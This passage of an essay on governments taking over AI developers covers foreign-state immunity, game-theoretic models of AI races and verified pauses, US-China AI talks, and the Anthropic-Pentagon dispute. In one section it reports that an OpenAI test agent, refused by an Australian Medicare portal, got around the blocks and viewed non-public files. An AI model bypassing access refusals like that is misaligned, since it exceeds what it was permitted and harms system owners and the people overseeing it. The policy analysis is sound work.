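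But the Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its owner, so if the American government took over OpenAI and went on selling ChatGPT in Paris, the Act would still cover ChatGPT. It would not cover a secret project that served only the armed forces, even if an accident in that project could harm just as many Europeans.

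### The agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how this might work. On 18 June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test in which an AI agent had to find information about public spending on medicine. The agent visited a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site refused some requests, the agent got around the blocks and viewed files that were not public, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

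The damage was slight. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The government was angrier about the delay. OpenAI noticed the intrusion in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in, but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. It did so by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security problems, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

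Albanese complained to Sam Altman. Australia opened a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence agency, and set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law needed to change. The government could refer the matter to the police, cancel contracts with OpenAI or restrict its products. OpenAI told ITPro that it was providing technical information to help the investigations. A penalty is not guaranteed, since a prosecutor might struggle to prove criminal intent when the company says its models "took actions we did not intend". Australia may also have been slow to respond. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that government emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

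If the agent had belonged to an American government laboratory, Albanese could have telephoned the president and asked for the same technical information, but the laboratory could have refused on grounds of secrecy. Australian police would have had little chance of questioning its staff. Australia could not have threatened the laboratory's sales if the laboratory sold nothing. If the laboratory had classified the incident, Australia might never have learned of it unless its own experts found the traces.

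### Why it is hard to sue a foreign government

Under foreign state immunity, the courts of one country generally cannot hear cases against the government of another. The most important exception is for commercial activity. Customers can usually sue a government that sells chatbot subscriptions, much as they could sue any other seller, but the people harmed by a test are not customers.

Australian law has another exception for deaths, injuries and damage to physical property that a foreign state causes through its actions in Australia. The Medicare incident would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt, the files were not physical property, and the agent was working for people in another country. Even a victim who won might be unable to collect, since courts cannot normally seize a foreign state's embassies or military equipment.

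Two American cases show how much the defendant's status matters. An American citizen living in Maryland accused the Ethiopian government of infecting his computer with spyware and recording his calls. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed his suit because part of the alleged wrong took place outside the United States. WhatsApp sued NSO Group, a private Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. NSO claimed immunity because it worked for foreign states, but another appeals court rejected that claim in 2021. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025, although the judge later cut this to about $4 million.

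An Australian victim might instead sue the American government in an American court. The Federal Tort Claims Act, under which the Nevada downwinders sued, excludes any claim "arising in a foreign country". In 2004 the Supreme Court held that this bars claims for any injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the mistake that caused it in the United States. The downwinders lost because officials had used their discretion, but a foreigner hurt abroad would lose even if officials had ignored a specific safety rule.

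The United States could choose to compensate foreign victims anyway. Tran notes that few scholars want a government to guarantee compensation for AI harms unless that government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A national owner would meet both conditions, but foreign victims would still depend on its goodwill or on pressure from their own governments.

### How foreigners can make a state pay

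Governments can apply such pressure by retaliating. In November 2013, leaked documents revealed that Australia's signals agency, which is now investigating OpenAI's agent, had tried to tap the Indonesian president's phone in 2009. Indonesia recalled its ambassador and suspended both military cooperation and joint work against people smuggling, a high priority for the Australian government. The two countries repaired the relationship the following year by agreeing not to use their intelligence services to harm each other's interests.

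Indonesia did not need a court to impose consequences that mattered to Australian ministers. But it could do so only after a leak four years later, and only because Australia wanted its help. Alliances give some victims similar influence, as Japan had after Castle Bravo. Australia hosts military facilities that the United States relies on, so an American laboratory would have reason to avoid embarrassing it. Yet Australia also depends on American protection, so its ministers might complain quietly and accept a poor answer.

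A state may hold back from doing harm that it could suffer in return. If American agents break into Chinese hospitals, Chinese agents may break into American ones. Harming foreigners can also damage a state's reputation, and other governments may stop trusting its systems or refuse to share information about accidents. This damage is usually small and slow to arrive, and a leader near the end of a term may leave it to a successor.

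A company's exposure for harm abroad depends largely on how much its victims buy and how well their courts and regulators work, whereas a state's depends on what the victims' government can withhold or threaten. The Marshall Islands has little power over either. A middle-sized country such as Australia has more to lose when a foreign government takes over an AI company, because its laws and market give it considerable power over a foreign company but far less over a foreign state.

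### When the state takes more risk than the firm

Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, all of it outside the owner's country. If the project succeeds, the state gains 25 units and the private firm gains 2, as in the earlier examples. The firm's owners could again lose 5, their whole investment, if foreign courts, customers and regulators can take all of it. Assume for now that nobody can retaliate against the state.

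| Owner | Loss counted | Acceptable risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm | 5 | 28.6 |
| State, full weight on foreigners | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| State, weight of 0.1 | 100 | 20.0 |
| State, weight of 0.05 | 50 | 33.3 |
| State, weight of 0.01 | 10 | 71.4 |
| State, zero weight | 0 | 100 |

A state that gives foreigners no weight accepts any risk short of certainty, because it counts a possible gain and no possible loss. The firm accepts a risk of up to 28.6 percent, although it may care no more about foreigners than the state does. In this case, national ownership makes the developer more dangerous. The state is more careful than the firm only if its weight on foreigners is above 0.0625. A state with zero weight would also stop at 28.6 percent if it expected retaliation from other countries to cause it a loss of 62.5 units, two and a half times its possible gain.

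The weight the state must give to foreign losses to be as careful as the firm depends on the size of the disaster. The firm's loss stays at 5 however many people die, while the loss the state counts grows with the damage abroad. A weight of 0.0065 would be enough if the disaster did 9,600 units of damage abroad, but the state would need a weight of 0.625 if it did only 100. So a takeover is most likely to increase the danger from moderate harms abroad, such as stolen savings, a regional blackout or a break-in at a hospital.

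The firm compares less favourably with the state if foreigners cannot reach its assets. If they could impose a loss of only 1 unit, the firm would accept a risk of up to 66.7 percent. The settlement after Bhopal suggests that such a small loss is realistic when the victims are poor. The reversal also disappears if the disaster would hurt the state's own citizens badly enough. If a loss of control reached every country, the invented state would count its 400 units of harm at home and accept a risk of only up to 5.9 percent, even with no concern for foreigners.

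### When states pay for foreigners' safety

No government fits the last row of the table exactly, and some spend a great deal on people abroad. Since 2003 the United States has spent more than $110 billion on PEPFAR, a programme against HIV, mostly in Africa. The US government credits it with saving about 25 million lives, at a cost of roughly $4,400 each.

That spending is strong evidence that the weight is above zero, but it does not show how far above. American agencies value an American life at around $10 million, so a weight of about 0.0004 is enough to justify paying $4,400 to save a foreigner. The government's true weight could be much higher, since it might have been willing to pay more. But this minimum is far below the 0.0625 that the state needed in the example, and even below the 0.0065 it needed for the largest disaster.

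Other payments partly protect the country that makes them. In the 1990s Sweden paid for safety improvements at Ignalina, a Soviet-built nuclear plant in Lithuania with the same type of reactor as Chernobyl. The improvements made Lithuanians safer, and they also protected Swedes, because fallout from an accident could have reached Sweden. A state that owned an AI developer would likewise protect foreigners whenever a precaution also made its own citizens safer. How much it valued foreigners' safety would matter for precautions that protected only foreigners, such as stopping AI agents from probing foreign hospitals during a test.

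A government can also quickly change how much weight it gives to harm to foreigners. In 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid and closed the US Agency for International Development, which had delivered much of PEPFAR's treatment. The administration exempted some HIV treatment, but many clinics had already closed or dismissed staff, and their patients could not vote on the decision or challenge it in court.

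## Whether national ownership ends the race or moves it between states

So far each state has decided alone whether to go ahead, but a national owner would have rivals. If the United States took over OpenAI, Anthropic and every other American developer, they would stop racing each other. Chinese developers would carry on, and the US government would have to choose how fast to develop AI with a foreign competitor behind it.

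### What makes a race dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

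Teams give up more safety when they mind a rival's success more. Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to mean how much a team minds. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success would be as bad as the disaster.

Suppose there are n teams with enmity e, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team considering a small cut to its safety level, s, compares two effects.

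1. The cut raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because it matters who wins only if the AI works.

2. The team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes disaster more likely.

The effects balance when s = μ / (e × n), so the probability of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n),

or zero if that number is negative. The number of teams and their enmity matter only through their product. A government that halves the number of teams gains nothing if enmity doubles.

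Suppose μ = 1 and there are four American teams and one Chinese team, each with an enmity of 0.4. The probability of disaster is then 50 percent. If the United States merges its four teams and enmity stays the same, the probability falls to zero. If the merger convinces both countries that losing would be as bad as the disaster, the probability returns to 50 percent. The other two columns below use Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for better-informed teams.

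| Teams and enmity | Probability of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability (percent) | If each team knows only its own (percent) | If every team knows them all (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.4 | 50 | 68 | 60 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.4 | 0 | 52 | 35 |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. If every team knows all the others' capabilities, the American merger makes disaster more likely once enmity rises above about 0.84. A secret national project would give its rival less to react to, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also prevent the trust that lowers enmity. They think encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and suggest joint projects between nations to reduce enmity.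 A purely national merger reduces the number of teams but doesn't reduce enmity.

A state may have more or less enmity than a firm. In the invented example from earlier sections, the firm counts a gain of 2 from success and a loss of 5 from a catastrophe. If a rival's success deprives the firm only of that gain, it loses 2 of the 7 units between its best and worst outcomes, an enmity of 0.29. The state counts a gain of 25 and a loss of 400, so on the same assumption its enmity is 25/425, or 0.06. But states may also fear what a victorious rival would do to them. An owner's cost of losing is the harm it expects, beyond the missed gain, if a rival reaches the most advanced AI first. The state's enmity exceeds the firm's if its cost of losing is more than about 96 units, roughly a quarter of what it would lose in a catastrophe.

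### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would change if Western countries merged their leading AI projects. Western labs would no longer have to rush to beat each other. The merged project could pool the labs' chips, move further ahead of China, and use that lead to pause. If the lead grew from six months to ten, for example, the project could stop for up to ten months at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken. It would also have fewer computer systems to defend and could use the government's best security, so its finished models would be harder to steal.

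Each of these benefits could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation might restrain several private labs almost as well. A merger would also remove some useful rivalry, since competing labs look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models, or trying to slow the United States down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan.

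The lead might also go unused. Suppose Congress pays for a national project to beat China. When the director asks for a ten-month halt, opponents will ask why taxpayers bought a lead only to give it away. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the reason for merging could make a pause politically harder even if the lead is longer.

Their best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They expect it to intensify the race with China, but their main concern is that a single project closely tied to the government would concentrate power and make a coup easier. They also put the danger from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Someone who thought that danger was much greater, and who expected China to respond weakly because it lacked chips, could accept most of their reasoning and still favour a merger.

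They also argue that the design of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, several private labs could continue but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI. This would slow them all at the dangerous stages without giving one organisation control of the technology.

### Deciding whether to join

A national owner has more to lose from a catastrophe than a firm does, so it could still stay out of a race that a firm would enter. Suppose a foreign rival will run a project with a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone, and an owner can start a second project with the same risk. If it does, the chance that both projects avoid catastrophe is 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), so joining raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent. If there is no catastrophe, the second project has a 50 percent chance of winning.

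Assume that losing the race does the firm no harm beyond the missed prize. If it stays out, it expects to lose 10 percent of 5, or 0.50. If it joins, it expects to gain 0.81 × ½ × 2 = 0.81 and to lose 0.19 × 5 = 0.95, for a net loss of 0.14. This is less than 0.50, so it joins.

The state expects to lose 40 if it stays out. If it joins, it expects to gain about 10 and lose 76, a net loss of about 66, so it stays out. It would join if the harm from losing the race were large enough. A state that stays out loses the race whenever the rival avoids catastrophe, which is 90 percent of the time, while a state that joins loses the race 40.5 percent of the time. Joining therefore lowers its chance of losing by 49.5 percentage points, and becomes the better choice once the harm from losing exceeds about 52, or 13 percent of the state's loss in a catastrophe.

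The threshold depends heavily on how much danger the second project would add.

| Risk of catastrophe from the second project (percent) | Cost of losing above which the state joins |
|---|---|
| 3 or less | Joins even if losing costs nothing |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 20 | 117 |

The firm joins at any risk below about 17 percent, even if losing the race would do it no harm. So national ownership can keep a developer out of a dangerous race, but only if officials believe their own project would be dangerous. Officials who trust their engineers to keep the risk at 2 percent will join the race.

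Now suppose the rival is another state with the same payoffs, neither has started, and each state's cost of losing is 100. A state that raced alone would expect to gain 22.5 and lose 40, so neither wants to race if the other holds back. But if either expects the other to start, it starts too. Each could then end up with −106 instead of zero, and credible promises from both sides not to race would be enough to prevent this. The firm would race even with no rival, since it expects to gain 1.8 and lose only 0.5.

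A race can be harder to stop when the danger is smaller. If each project carried a 3 percent risk, a state racing alone would expect to come out about 12 ahead, so it would be tempted to race whatever the other promised. If both raced, each would end up at about −59. Promises would not be enough, so the two states would need a way to detect cheating and respond to it.

### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

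Suppose instead that the second project adds no risk. This might happen if everyone uses the same methods and only the first system finished is dangerous. The state then faces a 10 percent chance of losing 400 whether or not it joins, so that risk doesn't affect its decision. Joining gives it a chance of winning the prize and avoiding defeat, so it joins, and so does the firm.

In the earlier two-way race, deploying cost 10 and carried a 10 percent risk of losing 100, so without pressure from a rival it was worthwhile only if the prize exceeded about 22. But if a state is sure that its rival will deploy unless it does so first, it faces the same risk either way, so it deploys once the prize exceeds about 11. Tan calls this the cancellation effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. With a prize of 15, for example, the state averages −6.5 if it deploys and −10 if it waits.

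Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region" because a state inside it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the upper limit would rise from 22 to 122 and the lower limit would stay at 11. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse because the lower limit depends on fear of the rival.

Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war gives it more reason to wait. In an AI race, a country that waits can still be destroyed by an accident with its rival's AI.

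If Tan's assumption holds, the main argument for national ownership fails at the moment of deployment. In the invented example, the state counts 80 times as much loss as the firm, but a loss it expects whether or not it deploys cannot change its choice. The assumption is a strong one, though, because two teams that train different systems can make different mistakes, and the table above shows that a few percentage points of extra risk are enough to keep out a state that would suffer little from losing the race. Tan also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that mutual restraint can be stable when the danger exceeds the advantage of moving first. In Tan's view, their finding applies to countries that have not yet started racing, while the cancellation effect applies once the race is under way.

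Beliefs about safety can make the problem worse. Suppose a government thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance. It believes that deploying first would cut the risk of a loss of 100 by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the government would deploy a system with no other value just to stop the rival from going first. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". American and Chinese officials could each believe that their own country is safer.

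### A cautious country and a rival that keeps racing

In Gan's earlier model of three labs, which had no foreign competitor, a common rule on speed cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds one, a country that starts six months behind the leader. At first, 81 percent of the country's progress comes from learning from the leader's work (diffusion). If the leader stops, the country has less and less to learn from and needs 12 months to catch up. The lag and the catch-up time again come from the AI Futures Project's scenario and are not estimates.

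Under the rule that gave 6 percent, the leading country's labs would spend 0.06 percent of their computing power on making AI more capable, and the foreign rival would overtake them after about 13.6 months. At the best steady pace that keeps the lead, they would spend 2.5 percent. The table gives the global probability of catastrophe under this pace and several other policies, assuming the rival races throughout.

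| What the leading country does | Global probability of catastrophe (percent) | From the leader's AI (percentage points) | From the rival's AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| Limits the monthly risk | 97 | 49 | 47 |
| Makes its researchers use older AI models | 87 | 51 | 36 |
| Keeps to the best steady pace | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 |

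The limit on monthly risk is the clearest example of domestic caution that backfires. On its own, it cuts the danger posed by the leader's AI from 75 to 65 percent. But it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. The rival then catches up, leaving the world with two highly dangerous projects instead of one. A pause near the beginning works better because the leader uses up its lead while the systems are less dangerous.

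These results assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes, perhaps because the winner can stop accidents elsewhere. If the rival instead continues until it also finishes, the 12-month pause reduces the global probability only from 99 to 94 percent. In that case, a national owner that slowed down alone would make its own laboratories safer but only slightly reduce the danger to its citizens.

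National ownership might help by preventing leaks. If better security halved the rate of diffusion, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. This supports Hadshar and Davidson's point about security. A government could also require private labs to meet the same security standard.

### How long a verified pause could hold

A pause by both countries avoids the problem of overtaking, but each could cheat. Gan works out when both would prefer to comply, using invented values for each outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If it advances in secret while the other waits, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Each country therefore has an incentive to cheat, and its worst outcome is to pause while the other cheats.

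1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country starts developing again and the cheat ends up with 1.0.

2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent. At that point a cheat gets 1.0 with probability 0.32 and 3.2 with probability 0.68, an average of about 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

3. Inspectors have only as long as the cheat needs to catch up. At the start of the pause this is 12 months. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. The time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, and inspections have to become more intense to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent.

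4. Neither country will pay more for inspections than it gains from the pause, which is 1.5.

In Gan's example, inspections cost too much once a cheat could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement, even though the visible gap between their systems has not changed. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already noted in 2025 that technological advances can make deterrence temporary, and Gan's model adds a way to calculate when it ends.

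The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspections cost half as much, the pause can hold until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it cannot begin. The limit falls to month 10.9 if each country needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. The second result suggests that a treaty limiting new chips would last longer. A promise by both sides to do equal safety research, verified along with the pause, extends the limit to month 25.5 because cooperation becomes more valuable.

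The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree to a pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's baseline figures, that agreement would fail within two years unless the two governments found cheaper inspections or other safeguards. Even during the months when a pause can hold, both countries might still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

### Whether two states would find it easier to agree

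Supporters of national ownership could argue that it makes such an agreement easier to reach. Gan cites Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane for the view that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Seven developers, four American and three Chinese, would form 21 pairs of rivals that had to trust each other, while two governments would form only one.

But governments do not have to own developers to bargain on their behalf. The United States could sign a treaty and then require private labs to obey it, as it does with companies that handle dangerous chemicals. The players in Gan's agreement game are governments, and they do not need to own the labs. Ownership would, however, let a government stop a training run without first passing a law or fighting a lawsuit.

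National ownership could also make inspections harder. A foreign inspector at a private data centre mostly sees company secrets, but would see government secrets if the state owned the centre and used it for military work. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Gan's calculation leaves out this security risk, so a pause might be harder for national projects to sustain than the 18.9-month figure implies.

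How a government takes over its labs would affect how its rival responds. Inviting inspectors and publishing limits on training would give the rival some evidence of restraint, while announcing a secret project to win would give it reason to do the same. If China then replaced about half of what it had been learning from American labs with its own research, in Gan's model it would need only 7.6 months to catch a paused leader instead of 12, and a verified pause would last 2.5 months instead of 18.9. A secretive project could therefore lengthen the American lead for a while but still leave less time to respond to cheating.

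Hadshar and Davidson offer a judgement about what China would do, and nobody has observed a great power's reaction to a takeover of this kind. The few-players argument is also weak, because national ownership does little to reduce the number of competing governments. The United States and China would be few in number whether or not they owned their labs, though ownership may change how much governments fear each other.

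### The United States and China at the end of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI while their main AI developers are still companies. At their September summit, they agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

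The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing tests could help both countries avoid accidents, but it would not slow either of them down.

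Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable AI may become.

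At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he added that "we have to be careful". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), a republished Epoch Times article, reports that he later spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi had asked for joint work to keep AI under human control.

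Frudd also quotes Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes this expects losing to be very harmful, and in the worked example such a state joins the race even when its own project adds considerable danger. Bessent's reasoning resembles Tan's saviour premium. He called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In Gan's model, limits on a rival's computing power give the leader more time to pause, but the administration has not said that it would use the time to pause.

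Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two countries' armed forces have also been discussing how to avoid accidents when their ships and aircraft meet. Even on that issue, work on a memorandum has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A verified pause on AI would require far more of both governments, since each would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

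## Military use, where harm to foreigners is intended

Most of the foreigners in the earlier examples suffer because an owner was careless or gave their losses too little weight. An AI agent under test might crash a hospital's computers in Indonesia because nobody had thought to block its access. Armed forces also use AI to do damage on purpose, and an owner might deploy an agent to shut down an enemy's air defences.

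### When damage counts as a gain

An owner that inflicts a harm on purpose counts it as a benefit, so the harm gets a negative weight rather than the zero it would get if the owner ignored it. Suppose a state has an AI system that can attack a rival's power grid. An attack would do 6 units of harm to the state, mostly through retaliation, and 50 to the rival. Engineers then discover that the attack would do twice as much damage as they thought.

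| Weight on the rival's losses | Net result if the rival loses 50 | Net result if the rival loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of 56 | Loss of 106 |
| 0 | Loss of 6 | Loss of 6 |
| −0.1 | Loss of 1 | Gain of 4 |

A government that gives the rival's losses full weight becomes more reluctant to attack when it learns that the damage would be 100 rather than 50. An indifferent government has no reason to reconsider. The hostile government would have held back at 50 but attacks at 100, because the damage is greater. The earlier argument for a larger harm share assumed that an owner wants to avoid the harms it counts, but an owner that wants the harm can become less cautious when it counts more of it.

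Governments that harm foreigners in war usually do so to stop an invasion or win the war, not because they want foreigners to suffer. Many people would support a country that used AI to disable the tanks of an invading army. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and require commanders to weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage. A lawful army therefore treats the loss of enemy tanks as a gain but still counts harm to nearby civilians against an attack.

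### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Deterrence is a harder case, because a government threatens terrible damage in the hope of never doing it. Suppose a state faces a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that would do it 100 units of harm. Threatening to retaliate cuts that chance to 1 percent, which prevents an average of 4 units of harm a year. But the weapons behind the threat also create a 0.5 percent annual chance of an accidental war, which would do 400 units of harm to the state and 9,600 to everyone else. The state's expected harm from such a war is 2 units a year, so it still gains from making the threat, while other countries' expected harm is 48 units a year.

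This state doesn't want a war, and it will pay for locks and alarms that make an accident less likely. It has little reason to make its weapons less destructive, since the prospect of destruction deters the rival. It may also keep them ready to fire at short notice so that the rival cannot destroy them first, which leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the system was wrong.

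Deterrence can make an owner careful about using a weapon while giving it a reason to build one. AI may fit this pattern badly. A missile still works after a government parades it through the capital, but if the government shows how its AI would break into a rival's power grid, the rival's engineers can repair the flaw. The government therefore has to keep the ability secret, which weakens the threat, and it may be tempted to attack before the rival finds the flaw.

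### Why a state owner might favour military work

A private developer can profit from selling weapons, but it usually has no enemies of its own, whereas a state may have several. Critics of national ownership can argue that a takeover would give frontier AI to the owner most likely to want to do damage abroad, and that the way governments work would push a laboratory further towards military use.

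When a private developer supplies the armed forces, the two sides negotiate over price and permitted uses, and either can refuse the deal. If the state owned the laboratory, the armed forces could take a request for military AI to the official who oversees it. The laboratory's director might welcome the request, because legislators who doubt the value of AI research may still fund it when generals say they need it.

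Military work also brings secrecy, so the laboratory would have to vet its staff and restrict what they published. Researchers who dislike weapons work might leave, and those who remained would hear fewer objections. With vetted staff and secure buildings already in place, the laboratory could start its next secret project more cheaply than the first.

Security officials answer for attacks they fail to prevent, while new medicines are another department's concern, so they care more about losing an AI race than about medical advances. A national owner influenced mainly by security agencies would probably give more computing power to code-breaking and cyberattacks than one influenced mainly by a health ministry.

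The history of American atomic energy supports the argument. In 1946 Congress transferred the technology from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, but the Commission spent its early years mainly on weapons. The agency that maintains the warheads still receives roughly half of the Department of Energy's budget. However, the atomic bomb came before nuclear power stations, whereas AI already has hundreds of millions of civilian users. A public utility that served them would have more reason to resist military demands than the Commission did.

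### Private developers already supply armed forces

The main objection is that private ownership has not kept frontier AI out of war. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, built special models for national-security customers and won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 its terms allowed the department to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

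The armed forces have reportedly used Claude in operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that they used it in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the war with Iran.

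Ownership may therefore make less difference to whether armed forces use AI than to whether anyone can set limits on that use. Anthropic and the Defense Department fought over the second question in 2026.

### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

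The department replied that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the armed forces fight. This argument has force because voters cannot remove a company's executives. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also claimed that Anthropic wanted officials to call it during operations to ask for exceptions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

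Anthropic resisted the department but did not ask it to give foreigners the same protection as Americans. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and neither limit would have stopped the department from using Claude to read foreigners' messages or break into their computers. The limit on autonomous weapons would mostly have protected foreigners, although Anthropic defended it mainly on grounds of reliability.

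On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he might declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

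The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Freedom Bunker says is normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The department relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
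| Decision | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |
| Effect | Cancels this designation | Lets the department exclude Claude from its own and its contractors' defence work |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that she also made an earlier temporary injunction permanent. The department had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. But once the department has installed a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what officials ask it to do. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

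Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would build Claude to refuse tasks the department believed it had paid for (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that they did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, in her view, a company that is open about the limits it enforces does not pose the sort of risk that lets the government blacklist it (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

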